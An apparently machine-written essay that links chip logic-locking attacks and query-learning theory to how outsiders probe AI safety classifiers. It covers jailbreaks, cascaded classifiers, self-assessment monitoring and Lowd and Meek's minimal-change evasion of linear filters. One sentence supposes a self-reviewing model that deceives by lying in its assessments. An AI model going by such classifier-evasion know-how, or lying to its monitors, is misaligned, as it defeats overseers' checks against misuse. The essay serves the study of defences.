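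SCONE, another scheme from 2025, adds inputs instead of keys. It takes a circuit with n inputs and calculates m extra ones from them, which seems to increase the number of input combinations from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, showed that it doesn't. Their example has three original inputs and two extra ones:

e₁ = x₁ XOR x₂

e₂ = x₂ XOR x₃

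XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Five wires could carry 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but x₁, x₂ and x₃ determine both extra values, so the extra inputs add no uncertainty and only 2³ = 8 combinations can occur in normal use.

In one version of SCONE, the chip itself calculates the extra inputs. Saha and colleagues found that an attacker with the netlist could recover the exact formulas for these inputs in every case they tested. They also recovered the formulas from a locked version of a real processor design, the ARM Cortex-M0. They propose more complicated, non-linear formulas and report that the representative attacks no longer expose the weakness. These formulas are harder to recover, but any fixed formula gives only one set of extra values for each original input, so only 2ⁿ combinations can occur and the rest are still missing.

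Tambe and colleagues studied a lock that hides a chip's outputs behind a constantly changing mask, generated from a 128-bit key. An attacker with the netlist could bypass the mask by reading the signals just before the chip applied it. Moving the masks to wires inside the circuit made them much harder to find. On the largest of three test circuits, they could be on any of more than 10⁴⁵ sets of wires. But if an attacker did locate the masks on a circuit with many masked wires, a solver could still calculate the key, because each clock cycle revealed many bits of the mask. Tambe and colleagues then reduced what each cycle revealed by limiting the mask to seven different bits. The solver failed to find the key within the time allowed, though a longer run or a different solver might succeed.

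### Counting the keys that remain

Most of these studies report whether an attack finished and how long it took. Neither figure tells a designer how much uncertainty an attacker still has after a given number of queries. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, measured this directly by counting the keys that fit all the answers so far. If the attacker has sent inputs x₁ to xₜ and received outputs y₁ to yₜ, the remaining keys are

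Vₜ = {K : C(xᵢ, K) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, t}

where C(x, K) is the output of the locked circuit for input x and key K. Taking log₂ of the number of keys in Vₜ gives the remaining uncertainty in bits, which Thornton could compare with the advertised key length.

The main measurement covered 70 published benchmark instances with advertised keys of 32 to 256 bits. Thornton used random queries, which need no solver and no knowledge of the netlist to choose. In every instance the remaining uncertainty was lower than the advertised key length, by between 4.65 and 152.09 bits. The amount varied greatly:

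| Circuit | Advertised key, in bits | Random queries | Bits remaining, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| c6288 | 32 | 11 | 0 |
| c6288 | 64 | 23 | 0 |
| c880 | 64 | 38 | 8.49 |
| c1908 | 64 | 16 | 59.35 |
| c5315 | 128 | 56 | 13.91 |
| c5315 | 256 | 31 | 103.91 |

How much of the key an attacker could recover usually depended more on the circuit than on the locking method. For both instances of the multiplier c6288 in the table, a handful of random inputs revealed the entire key. Attackers generally recovered less of the key for c432, whichever method protected it.

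Thornton also compared three kinds of lock on the same small adder, each with a 24-bit key. With a SARLock-type lock, each query ruled out exactly one candidate key, so 16,776,916 of the original 16,777,216 remained after 300 queries. With gates deliberately placed to interfere with one another, eight random queries revealed the whole key. With randomly placed gates, the number of candidate keys stopped falling at 8,192. Those 8,192 keys make the circuit behave identically, so an attacker could use any of them. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, thirteen of the 24 key bits added no protection.

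A large number of remaining keys doesn't always mean the designer's secret is well protected. Most of Thornton's figures are only upper limits on how much of the secret is left, and for 13 of the 70 instances the count had not settled when the measurement stopped.

Random queries can also make a lock look stronger than it is. In a separate family of 24 benchmarks, random queries ruled out no keys for one type of lock. On one lock of this type with a 32-bit key, a solver needed only ten chosen queries and three seconds to rule out all but equivalent keys, which showed that the key was effectively 7.56 bits long. On another, the solver took 35 minutes to find its first useful query. Choosing queries well can greatly reduce how many the attacker needs, but computing time may then become the main obstacle.

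Thornton counted keys only for circuits without memory. The same method could in principle cover a circuit with memory by copying it once for each time step, but it is still an open question how quickly the work would grow with the number of steps.

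## When a hidden function can be learned from its answers

Thornton's key counts fell quickly for some locks and barely moved for others, but simple arithmetic limits how fast any such count can fall. Suppose an outsider starts with n equally likely candidates, and every query gets a yes or a no. After t queries there are at most 2ᵗ possible records of answers, even if the outsider uses each answer to choose the next query. Two candidates that would produce the same record look identical, so to tell all n apart the outsider needs

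2ᵗ ≥ n, or t ≥ log₂ n

Identifying one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average. For the 2³² candidates in the 2017 experiments, an attacker therefore needs at least 32 yes-or-no answers on average, though a lucky attacker might finish sooner.

Most queries remove much less than one bit. If p is the share of the remaining candidates for which the answer would be yes, then the answer is worth on average

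H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This reaches 1 only when p is one half. Thornton therefore recommends the query whose answer is hardest to predict, though that only guarantees the best expected result one step ahead. A guess at a 20-bit password is a very poor query by this measure. It separates one candidate from about a million others and is worth about 0.00002 bits.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that an outsider may need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses to be certain of an n-bit password. In the worst case, the opponent has not yet settled on a password and answers no to every guess while at least two strings remain possible. Those answers are consistent with any string the outsider hasn't tried, so each guess rules out only one. A 20-bit password can therefore take 1,048,575 guesses, whereas the counting bound alone would allow 20, and SARLock relies on the same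 gap.

### Telling machines apart by experiment

Passwords are an extreme case, and the theory of machines with memory began with a more general question. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Moore (1956) imagined an experimenter who can send inputs to a sealed machine and read its outputs but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of states, and Moore asked how long an experiment must be to reveal a difference between two of them.

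If the machine has n states and two of them ever respond differently, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will show the difference. We can group the states by their responses to single inputs, then regroup them by their responses to sequences of two inputs, three inputs and so on. Once adding an input splits no group, no longer sequence will split one, so every step before that must split at least one group. There are at least two groups after the first step and there can never be more than n, so the splitting is over by step n − 1.

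The same reasoning works for two separate machines, because the experimenter can treat them as one machine with all the states of both. If they have n and p states, any difference in their behaviour shows up within n + p − 1 inputs. For the one-bit machine with a hidden AND or OR gate, each candidate has two states, so the limit is three inputs, and two were enough. The limit can be far higher than necessary, as it is for the processor circuit b14, where sequences of ten inputs were enough.

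Moore also proved that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, there is another machine that would give the same results but behave differently on some further input. The second machine might, for instance, contain a counter that changes its behaviour after a billion steps. Counting requires extra states, so the theorem is no longer an obstacle once the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. The chip attacker knows such a limit because the netlist shows every flip-flop.

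A reset button also helps the attacker, because it lets them start every query from a known state. Without it, the first input may send two different starting states into the same state, and no later observation can then reveal which one the machine started in.

### What Angluin's teacher supplies

Moore's results concern what an experimenter can learn in principle. In 1987 Angluin gave an efficient method for learning finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. If the smallest automaton that matches the hidden machine's answers has n states, the method recovers that automaton exactly. The time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n and of m, the length of the longest counterexample it receives.

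Those counterexamples come from a teacher who answers two types of question. In a membership query, the learner names a string and the teacher says whether the hidden automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the automaton. The teacher either confirms that the guess is right for every possible string or returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the guess and the hidden automaton disagree. Angluin's term for a teacher who can answer both types is a "minimally adequate teacher". The method has to work whichever counterexample the teacher picks, however unhelpful it is.

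The learner starts with membership queries. Two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. The learner records the answers in a table, with a row for each string and a column for each ending. If adding one more symbol to a string produces a pattern of answers not yet in the table, the learner has found a new state. Once no new patterns appear, the table describes a complete automaton, which the learner submits as a guess. Every counterexample exposes at least one missing state, so the learner never needs more than n guesses.

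It is easiest to see how much the teacher gives away when the automaton accepts only one secret string of n bits. Such an automaton needs only n + 2 states. The learner's first membership queries will probably all get the answer no, so the learner guesses that the automaton accepts nothing. The only possible counterexample is the secret string, so the teacher has to reveal it. Angluin proved that if the teacher could say only that the guess was wrong, the learner might again need 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

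A real oracle answers only membership queries, meaning it gives the output for one input at a time. A login prompt will reject a wrong password, but it can't check a theory of which passwords work and show where the theory is wrong. Likewise, a chip can't confirm a guess at its whole function or supply an input on which the guess fails.

One substitute is to test each guess on random inputs. Suppose the learner will accept a guess that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and will tolerate a probability δ of ending up with a worse one. For the i-th guess, the number of random tests required is

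qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

rounded up. A guess that is wrong more often than ε would pass that many tests with a probability of at most δ/2ⁱ, and over all the guesses these probabilities add up to no more than δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first guess needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993.

Random testing takes little effort, but it guarantees only that the learner's guess is "probably approximately correct" for inputs drawn the way the test inputs were. For the automaton with one secret string, the guess "accepts nothing" would pass almost any number of uniformly random tests, so the learner could meet this standard without finding the string. People still use such methods on real systems. *Model Learning*, a survey, traces the field back to Angluin's 1987 paper and mentions that security researchers call the technique protocol state fuzzing.

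The attack on camouflaged chips instead used a model checker to find where candidate circuits disagreed, so the attacker needed nobody to supply counterexamples. This worked because the attacker had taken a chip apart and had a netlist that defined every candidate in advance. By Moore's theorem, an outsider who knew neither the wiring nor the number of flip-flops could not rule out some larger machine that gave the same answers.

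### Functions that stay hidden from random examples

Angluin's method might suggest that any small hidden machine will give itself away sooner or later. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved otherwise for a learner who sees random examples and can't choose them. Each example is an input together with the hidden function's answer. The learner has to produce a rule that predicts the answers to new inputs from the same source, and the rule may take any form as long as a computer can evaluate it quickly. Kearns and Valiant ask for very little accuracy. For inputs of n bits, the rule has to be right with probability at least

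1/2 + 1/p(n)

where p is some polynomial, so a slight advantage over coin-tossing is enough.

Their theorem covers Boolean formulas, finite automata and shallow circuits of threshold gates, which they describe as simplified neural networks. In each case the hidden function's size is at most polynomial in n. If a learner could achieve even this slight advantage in polynomial time, for every such function in one of these classes and every source of examples, someone could use it to decrypt messages sent with the RSA cipher. They could also use it to factor certain products of two large primes, and to decide whether a number is a perfect square modulo such a product. Cryptographers assume that no polynomial-time method can do any of these things, but nobody has proved it. A fast way to factor large numbers would disprove all three assumptions.

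RSA shows how the proof works. The owner of a key picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N and an exponent e. The owner also keeps a secret exponent d, chosen so that ed leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Encrypting a number x and decrypting the result y are then

y = xᵉ mod N and x = yᵈ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder on division by N. With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33, and e = 3 goes with d = 7. The number 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves remainder 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and taking the remainder gives 4 again.

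Suppose the hidden function takes an encrypted number y and outputs whether the original number x was odd or even. Anyone can produce examples of this function by choosing x and then encrypting it, so examples reveal nothing that an eavesdropper couldn't have produced alone. A learner who could predict odd or even slightly better than chance would have broken RSA, because an earlier result by Alexi and colleagues converts that small advantage into a way of recovering all of x. The hidden function is still small, because Kearns and Valiant include the successive squares of y in each input, and a circuit with d built in only has to multiply the right ones together.

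The theorem is about the hardest members of each class. Many formulas and automata are easy to learn, and the theorem can't establish that a particular one is hard to learn.

### When choosing the queries doesn't help

Someone who can choose which inputs to query may be able to learn a hidden function even when random examples aren't enough. Kearns and Valiant point out that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples but easy if the learner can also make membership queries, that is, get the automaton's answer on inputs of the learner's choice. Random tests can replace the equivalence queries the learner would otherwise need. A small automaton can therefore hide an RSA secret from someone who sees only random examples, but not from someone who can also query it.

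*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) shows that the other two classes remain hard even with membership queries. Under the same three assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can use such queries to predict all small Boolean formulas, or all small threshold circuits of some fixed depth. Although a single automaton is learnable, the same hardness result applies to combinations of automata, such as a device that accepts a string if at least one of several automata does.

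Angluin and Kharitonov needed a stronger cipher than plain RSA for their proof. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can have any number of encrypted texts decrypted before receiving the one they are trying to break. If a cipher withstands this attack, then by definition nobody can efficiently learn its decryption function by asking for decryptions. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that small formulas and circuits can decrypt some ciphers with this property.

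Angluin and Kharitonov's second construction makes an oracle nearly useless by design. It changes a hidden formula so that it outputs 0 unless the input carries a valid digital signature. The learner can't forge signatures, so every new query returns 0. Only queries about signed examples are informative, and the learner has already seen those examples with their answers. Restricting the permitted inputs can have a similar effect. Angluin and Kharitonov note that, under their assumptions, even single automata can become unlearnable if the learner may ask only about strings from a certain subset.

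The clearest case of a function that withstands questioning is older than either of these papers. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, defined what cryptographers now call a pseudorandom function. It is really a family of functions, one for each k-bit key r. Anyone who has r can compute fᵣ quickly. Anyone without it can ask for the value of fᵣ at inputs of their choice, and still can't tell fᵣ from a function whose every value came from coin tosses. More exactly, for any polynomial-time test T, any polynomial Q and all large enough k,

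| Pr(T accepts fᵣ) − Pr(T accepts a random function) | < 1/Q(k)

where r is random and T may query whichever function it faces.

The construction uses a generator G that stretches a short random string into one twice as long, which no efficient test can distinguish from random. Let G₀ be the left half of its output and G₁ the right half. To compute fᵣ, one starts with the key r and reads the input one bit at a time, applying G₀ for each 0 and G₁ for each 1. For example, the value for the input 01 is G₁(G₀(r)). A 128-bit input takes only 128 steps, although the key determines values for all 2¹²⁸ inputs. Goldreich and colleagues showed that if no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from random, none can distinguish the function from a random one. According to Angluin and Kharitonov, Valiant used these functions to show that general Boolean circuits are unpredictable even with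 membership queries, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The counting bound doesn't measure this protection. Suppose the key and each answer are 128 bits long. Two answers supply up to 256 bits, and almost certainly only one key fits both. But no efficient method can find that key, because such a method could also be used to tell the function from a random one. When a key count like Thornton's reaches one, the answers determine the key, but finding it may still be infeasible.

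### Why a key can be safe where a design is not

A cryptographer can make a pseudorandom function as complicated as possible, because it only has to be unpredictable to people without the key. The key is random, so an attacker has nothing to base a guess on. The security argument already allows for everyone knowing the rest of the system, as Shannon assumed they would.

Unlike a cipher, a chip's circuit is designed for some other job, such as controlling an engine or decoding a video. As a result, many outputs depend on only a few of the hidden gates at a time, and an attacker can pick inputs that isolate those gates. This may be why even failed runs of the 2017 attack often identified most of the hidden gates. With a good cipher, an attacker who has half of the key right sees no sign of progress.

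Adding a key to an ordinary circuit isn't enough to stop an attacker from learning its function. In the chip locks that attackers broke, each key bit fed into gates that served another purpose, so an attacker could isolate that bit's effects in much the same way.

These results don't prove that every secret design can be learned from its answers. Kearns and Valiant's hard-to-learn formulas are designs in a sense, and the circuits s5378 and s9234 mostly resisted attack. But nobody has proved that those two circuits are hard to learn, whereas the protection of a pseudorandom function rests on an assumption that cryptographers state openly and have spent decades trying to break.

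A designer can't always protect a classifier by making it behave like a pseudorandom function. A spam filter built that way would be impossible to copy by querying it, but it would be useless because its verdicts would look random. A useful filter has to treat messages that resemble known spam differently from those that don't, and an outsider can exploit that regularity to copy it.

### Exact recovery, a close copy or one mistake

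How hard a function is to learn also depends on what the outsider wants from it. Exact recovery means finding a rule h that matches the hidden function f everywhere:

h(x) = f(x) for every input x

A close copy may be wrong on a small share of the inputs that are likely to turn up. If D describes how likely each input is, the condition is

Pr(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D

An outsider who wants to cause just one mistake can do so without a rule that predicts the system's answers, by finding a single input that the system handles wrongly, such as a spam message that gets through a filter.

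Learning a hidden function exactly can take far more queries than learning it approximately. For example, recovering an n-bit password exactly may take 2ⁿ − 1 guesses. A function that rejects every input closely approximates the password check without any queries, since it is wrong on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. That copy is useless to someone trying to break in, because the input it gets wrong is the password.

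With a spam filter, the single mistake is the valuable thing, and it may be much easier to get than either sort of copy. Earlier work on spammers and filters had assumed an attacker who knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption, which they considered unrealistic, and asked how much an attacker needs to learn. Their attacker has a message in mind and wants a version of it that the filter won't flag, changed as little as possible. They measure the change with a cost function:

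a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

Here xᴬ is the message the spammer would ideally send, xᵢ is the i-th feature of the altered message (such as whether it contains a certain word), and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1, changing three such features has a cost of 3.

In Lowd and Meek's definition, the attacker succeeds by finding an unflagged message whose cost is the lowest possible, or within a fixed factor of it. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. The attacker starts with one example that the filter flags and one that it doesn't, and can query any combination of features. The definition doesn't include a distribution D, and the attacker can succeed while being wrong about how the filter treats almost all messages.

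Lowd and Meek proved that this is possible for linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features to get a score and flag anything above a threshold. For features that vary continuously, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that evades the classifier. For yes-or-no features where every change counts equally, the attacker can evade it with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their algorithms also worked on real spam data. Hiding the weights and threshold of such a filter therefore only forces the spammer to make a manageable number of queries.

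Copying a filter can be arbitrarily harder than finding one gap in it. For example, a filter could let through every message of fewer than ten words and apply one of Kearns and Valiant's hard formulas to the rest. No efficient learner could predict its verdicts on long messages from random examples, but anyone could get a short message through. But an attacker's altered message must stay close to the original, so this gap might not help a spammer with a long sales pitch.

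The theorem covers linear classifiers, which are among the simplest, and doesn't establish how many queries an attacker would need against a more complicated one. It also depends on the cost function. The spammer cares whether the message still sells anything, and the number of altered words is only a rough measure of that. A message with few altered words can still make no sense to the person who receives it.

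## What AI companies hide about their classifiers, and how this differs from a chip

The filter in Lowd and Meek's theorem was one formula that judged one message at a time. AI companies now put several classifiers around a large model to check different parts of a conversation at different moments.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the text and images a user gives the image generator and blocks generation if any of them violates policy. The monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so a request that looked harmless can still fail the second check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes the same output check for a later version.

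A reply can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes an "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation. When human testers attacked it, it cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) by more than half, but it increased computing costs by 50%.

To reduce computation, Anthropic put two classifiers in a row. The first screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, which is more accurate but needs more computation. The first classifier doesn't refuse anything, so its false alarm rate can be higher. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges, and the second wrongly flags 1% of those it receives, then out of a million harmless exchanges, 50,000 reach the second classifier and 500 are wrongly refused.

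The drawback is that the system blocks a harmful exchange only if both classifiers flag it. If the first catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. Improving the second classifier can't raise the total above 99%.

Companies care how much computing power these checks use because they run them on so much traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system added 23% to computing requirements and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and treats both figures as obstacles to using that system in practice. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which works out how a written policy applies to a piece of content. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power, but it lets OpenAI change the policy faster than it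 could retrain a classifier.

Developers can also read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a conversation. A small classifier trained on these numbers is called a probe. It takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. A probe is a little like a scan chain that only the chip's maker can use, since it lets the company see internal state that users can't.

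### A model that reviews its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described another method, self-assessment, in which Claude reviews each conversation right after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each reply and Claude responds with a compact report. The report states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, the priority for human review and whether Claude refused, and it gives a one-sentence reason.

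On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so missing a harmful conversation that the classifier also missed does not count against self-assessment.

The method needs little extra computation because the model still has its calculations for the conversation in memory and only has to write a few more words. It adds less than 2% to computing costs, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. According to the same report, Anthropic trained Claude to imitate example assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude then practised in simulated conversations and earned points for, among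 other things, naming the right type of harm and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, self-assessment still caught almost as many of these conversations. A probe, by contrast, recognises only the categories its developers chose in advance. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at a 1% false-positive rate. But a self-assessing model inherits its teacher's blind spots, and one that had learned to deceive people could also lie in its assessments.

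凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment as a live filter would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers know at once that an attempt has failed and can try again. Anthropic therefore hides the assessments from users and doesn't use them to block replies. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and the safety team investigates accounts with repeated serious flags. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

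The company can therefore keep even the classifier's verdict secret. A chip maker can't do this, because a chip's users must be able to see its outputs.

### What a user sees

Most blocking classifiers give the user some visible sign that they have acted. When a classifier stopped a request to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The trigger could be very sensitive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch, although the model later answered it normally.

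ChatGPT responds more severely to attempts to find child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a warning that explains the consequences and points the user towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

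In June 2026 Anthropic tried hiding a safeguard that acted on live requests to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's explanation that Fable 5 would give less effective answers in these cases without telling the user, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

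The company soon dropped the idea. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, it promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead, with more false positives as a result. Hiding a classifier's verdict gives attackers less information, but it also means honest users can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

### Why companies can't simply lower the threshold

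A company could try to make up for what outsiders learn about a classifier by lowering the score at which it flags a request. But this would also flag more harmless requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged. At 1%, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 wrong flags.

Harmful conversations are usually much rarer, so the wrong flags can easily outnumber the right ones. Let h be the number of harmful conversations and b the number of harmless ones, d the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and f its false-positive rate. Then

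share of flags that are right = dh / (dh + fb)

Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations alongside the million harmless ones, and the classifier catches 78 of them. It raises 10,078 flags, and fewer than 1% of them are correct. If each flag blocks a reply, 10,000 harmless conversations get interrupted. If each flag goes to a human reviewer, reviewers read about 129 conversations for each harmful one they find. A priority score helps because reviewers can start with the worst cases.

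Small tests can't show whether a classifier's false-positive rate is low enough. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives. But a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 harmless examples, and it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of a million real conversations.

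With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted many wrong flags by setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. As a result, someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually get help only with something low-risk. This protection doesn't depend entirely on secrecy, because even if an outsider found the exact boundary, the requests allowed just past it would be mostly harmless.

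A better classifier can reduce the number of wrong flags without missing more harmful content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for images of child sexual abuse would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct.

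### What the companies publish and withhold

Companies publish quite a lot about how their classifiers work in general. They withhold more of what someone would need to reproduce a particular classifier's decisions:

| System | Published | Shared with selected outsiders | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blocking classifiers | General design, types of request they block, some test results | Early access to the safeguards for government testers | Weights, scores, thresholds and redacted details |
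| Anthropic's self-assessment | How it works, what each assessment covers, detection rates | – | The assessments of users' conversations |
| OpenAI's Moderation tool | Category definitions, outline of the training data, test results, scores | – | Weights, thresholds, the full training data |
| OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier | Architecture, definitions, test results | Use of the classifier, for approved organisations | Weights, training images |
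| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Weights | – | Any policy that the organisation using it keeps private |

The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out proprietary information, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives similar reasons for withholding details, and adds that all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted version. Kerckhoffs would probably have objected to relying on a secret shared with so many people, although the company can replace a classifier more easily than an army can replace its codebooks.

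Some of the redactions therefore protect the company from competitors. This makes it hard for an outsider to judge how much secrecy the company thinks it needs for safety.

OpenAI's Moderation tool is more open than most. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines every category of harm and gives examples, such as "how to shoplift" for illicit advice. But it describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public information, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic examples.

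The published test results don't show which thresholds OpenAI chose. For each category, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of harmful content that the classifier catches. The curve shows how the two change as the threshold moves, and the area under it summarises the results across all thresholds in one number, where 1 is perfect. The tool's scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, so it is less reliable on threats.

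A researcher who only wants to compare how harmful two replies are can use the tool's scores without knowing its threshold. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the highest of the tool's category scores to measure how harmful a model's reply is.

A company can publish a lot about a sensitive classifier without releasing it. For its child-abuse image classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that covers the classifier's architecture, data, test results and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the field had previously relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers. They point to one result that OpenAI could easily have kept private. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for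 the other racial groups reported.

OpenAI limits who can use this classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation has to apply for access and be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity. Most people therefore can't send it queries, although they can read how well it performs. By contrast, any customer can query the guarded Fable 5 model, but outsiders know less about its classifiers.

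### Classifiers with public weights

OpenAI has also released safety classifiers that anyone can download. These models, described in the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, read a policy that the user supplies and judge whether a text violates it. They show their full reasoning, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify and redistribute them.

Someone who downloads such a model knows far more than the chip attacker did. They have all the weights and can read every activation, which is like having a complete netlist and a working scan chain. They can also run as many tests as they like on their own computer, where the original developer can't see them. If they find a weakness, OpenAI can release a better version but can't change the copies people already have.

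An organisation that uses one of these models can still keep its policy private. The policy is then like the key in a cipher, because the organisation can change it without retraining the model. But a policy is a weaker secret than a random key. Most organisations that run a public forum prohibit roughly the same things, so an outsider could guess much of the policy without querying the model.

### Comparing the chip and the classifier

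A company that keeps its weights private presents the outsider with a different problem from the one El Massad and colleagues solved in 2017:

| | Camouflaged chip | Typical safety classifier with private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Known, apart from the functions of some gates | Known in outline |
| Candidates | A finite list, such as 2³² | No list the outsider could use |
| Attacker's goal | A copy that works on every input | One harmful request that gets a useful answer |
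| Answer to a query | Every output pin at every step | Often a verdict and a category, sometimes nothing |
| Reset | Complete, before every query | A new conversation, but the company can keep the account's history |
| Repeating a query | Gives the same outputs | May give a different reply and verdict |
| Who sees the queries | Only the attacker | The attacker and usually the company |
| After a successful attack | Chips already sold stay as they are | The company can change the classifier |

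An outsider knows less about a classifier's design than the chip attacker knew about the chip's, which favours the AI company. The chip attacker's method depended on a netlist that defined every candidate. An outsider facing a classifier doesn't know how many weights it has or how they fit together. Even if they knew it had a billion weights of 16 bits each, there would be 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and no existing solver could analyse them the way NuSMV analysed 32 gates. Moore's theorem also applies, because the outsider knows no limit on the system's size. The success of the 2017 attack is therefore poor evidence that an outsider could recover a classifier exactly.

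Someone who wants a dangerous answer needs to get past the classifier only once, even after a thousand failures, whereas a chip thief who has identified 30 of 32 gates may still have a useless copy. But a classifier's mistake doesn't always lead to harm, because the main model may still refuse, the answer may be wrong, or the request may fall within the safety margin. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be of this minor kind.

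An outsider learns much less from a classifier's verdict than from a chip's outputs. If a classifier flags 1% of the requests someone sends, each verdict gives them about 0.08 bits of information on average, by the binary entropy formula H(p). An attacker studying the processor circuit b14 could read 54 output pins at every step. This difference matters mainly to someone who wants to copy the classifier.

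Randomness also makes the answers less reliable. The chip attacker could discard a candidate after a single mismatch, because the chip always gave the same outputs after a reset. AI models often choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce one reply that an output classifier blocks and another that it doesn't. An outsider has to send a request repeatedly to estimate how often it gets through, though the variation can help an attacker who needs only one success.

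Those repeated requests usually pass through the AI company's own computers, so the company can compare requests that look harmless individually and notice a pattern. A chip attacker works in private, and the maker may never learn of the attack. Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, which makes it harder to find such patterns. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

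The company can also respond to the flaws it finds. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it reported blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When Anthropic reviewed the bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) it had run between April and September 2026, it already had three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers to compare. An outsider's knowledge of a classifier can therefore go out of date within months, while a chip thief's remains good for as long as the chip is in use.

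## How well hidden classifiers have held up against outsiders

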